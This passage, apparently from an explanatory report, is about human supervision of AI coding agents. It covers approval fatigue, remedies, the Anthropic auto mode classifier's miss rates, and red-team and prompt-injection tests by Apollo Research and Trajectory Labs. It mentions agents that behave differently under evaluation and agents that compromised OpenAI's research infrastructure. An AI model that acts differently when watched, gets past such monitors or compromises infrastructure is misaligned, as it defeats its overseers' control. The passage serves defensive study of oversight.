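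No study seems to have tested experienced developers before and after months of supervising agents. It is reasonable to accept that supervisors become less careful during a session, while a lasting loss of ability is plausible but unproven. The conflicting colonoscopy studies are a reason not to assume that such a loss would be large or permanent.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

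| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question such as what evidence would change one's mind |
| Choice of decisions | Asking for approval only when it matters; reviewing related actions together |
| Monitoring of supervisors | Planting errors; tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant |
| Training | Doing the underlying work regularly without AI |
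| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Job design | Choosing supervisors who know the subject and don't benefit from approval; removing output targets |

Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies on people who supervise agents, and some could conflict. More friction could worsen approval fatigue if it applied to every command, so it should probably apply only to a few important decisions. Since users already reject 39% of plans, the planning stage looks like a good place to add it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance.

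The company in He and colleagues' study shows why job design matters. Its managers counted merged changes, which rewarded developers for producing code but gave reviewers no credit for blocking it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence of adaptation, although these users also increasingly switch off approvals.

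Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. One reply is that they would help, but explanations can be wrong and supervisors may not read them closely. Better explanations and records also can't give supervisors a break or change how employers reward them.

Some people expect *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Organisations need safeguards for the agents they already use, and tired supervisors' approval is a poor signal for training better agents.

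Anthropic's experiment raises the question of whether it is worth preserving people's attention for every task. If software catches more than six times as many dangerous commands as people do, an employer might do better to save her staff's attention for other decisions. Under Gan and Gan's model, she would then let their skill at judging commands fade.

### How agents compare with older systems

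Five conditions make it easier for a person to act as a fallback. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each holds at a check-in desk, in a cockpit, for a robotaxi and for an AI agent.

| Condition | Check-in desk | Cockpit | Robotaxi | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person can do the task unaided | Mostly, but not at full volume | Yes, with recent practice | Usually, though many remote staff can't drive the car | Often, but more slowly, and not in an unfamiliar field |
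| Failure is visible | Usually | Often, though the cause may be unclear | When the car asks for help or stops | When a test fails, but often not when the work looks right |
| The system can stop safely | Yes | No, someone has to keep flying | Usually, but a stopped car can block the road | Usually, unless it has already done something irreversible |
| There is time to act | Minutes or more | Sometimes only seconds | Seconds or less before a collision, longer once stopped | Plenty if the action waits for review, little if it doesn't |
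| The system doesn't behave differently because someone is watching | Yes | Yes | Generally | Uncertain |

Most of an agent's work can wait, unlike the work of flying an aircraft. A developer can leave a doubtful change until the morning, so sudden takeovers, like the one the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle, are less of a problem with coding agents. The developer's job is more like that of an airport X-ray screener, who looks for rare dangerous items among many harmless ones.

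This advantage disappears when an agent can send a message, move money or delete data without waiting. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions through its public interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. The estimate relies on Claude's own classifications of the actions.

Failures are harder to notice with agents than with most older systems. A broken check-in kiosk leaves a passenger unable to check in, but an agent's faulty code can look tidy and pass its tests. A developer working in a programming language she barely knows may not notice the fault or be able to fix it.

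Spot checks and planted errors are informative only if the agent behaves similarly when nobody is checking. This is rarely a concern with older machines, because an autopilot works the same way whether or not the pilot is looking. But Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which agents behaved differently in real use than in evaluations. The difference need not be intentional, since tests are often simpler than real work. An organisation should therefore also track what happens in ordinary use, such as faults that customers report later.

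### Supervision without one attentive person

The simplest way to rely less on a supervisor's attention is to limit what an agent can do. If it has no access to customer records, nobody has to watch for it sending them to the wrong place. Willison prefers this approach because he worries about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But an agent with little access can't do much useful work, and someone has to set up each new permission.

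Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

Making actions reversible also helps. In the design Anthropic describes, an agent can edit files inside its own project without a check because version control lets the developer review and undo the edits. An airline could similarly have an agent prepare refunds for payment at the end of the day. Reversibility is useful only if someone notices the mistake before the deadline, so a person still has to review the agent's work in that time.

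Automated checks can make human review easier by removing most of the harmless cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who approves every action sees one dangerous request in a thousand, and people are bad at noticing anything that rare. In early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real dangerous ones. At those rates, it would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so about one in six actions would be dangerous for a person who reviewed only the blocked ones.

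The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. After most blocks, the agent looks for another way to proceed. If it can't make progress, it turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

When auto mode failed to block a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a set of changes doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite the project's history. The user is well placed to settle such doubts because she knows what she meant. The handover rule would therefore have the system ask her what she intended and leave software to detect dangerous commands.

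Sampling lets an organisation study a few cases carefully instead of glancing at all of them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes a week, 2% of them seriously faulty, and staff have time to review 50 properly. A random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance. This is a good way to discover that something is going wrong, but on average 19 of each week's 20 faulty changes go unreviewed, so staff should still review the most dangerous changes every time.

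### AI help for reviewers

In 2024, research on AI-assisted review was mostly experiments, such as the debates before less informed judges. By 2026, some companies routinely used AI review, as the 84% figure from He and colleagues shows. But most of the recent evidence is about AI reviewing in place of people, and much less is about whether AI makes human reviewers better.

Auto mode's check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent can't influence it. Anthropic found that the check performed worse when it also included the agent's explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Human reviewers could also benefit from relying less on the agent's explanations, since the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often relied on the agent's own plan or summary.

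Outside testing has improved the automated check. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research tried attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, though it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. These were artificial attacks built to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

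Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that auto mode itself prevents attacks, because they succeeded just 0.09% of the time when Anthropic's latest models ran without it.

AI can also help people understand work they still have to judge. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had an agent diagram how data moved through a large set of changes, which made it easier to see whether the parts connected properly. The same developer gave two agents the same request and was more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and two systems trained on similar data may make the same ones. The diagram could also be wrong, so a reviewer should compare part of it with the code.

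Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Where the law requires a competent human overseer, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk uses, an automated check can support the overseer but not replace them.

Gaube and colleagues want one group of people to correct individual outputs, a second to look for patterns, and a third to enforce legal and contractual duties. A supervisor watching several agents can't do all three jobs well. But the people in the other groups need the authority to stop the agents as well as to write reports about them.

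OpenAI used that authority in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. A shutdown like this doesn't require anyone to be watching a particular agent at the right moment, but managers have to be willing to interrupt valuable work, and it can't undo what the agents have already done.
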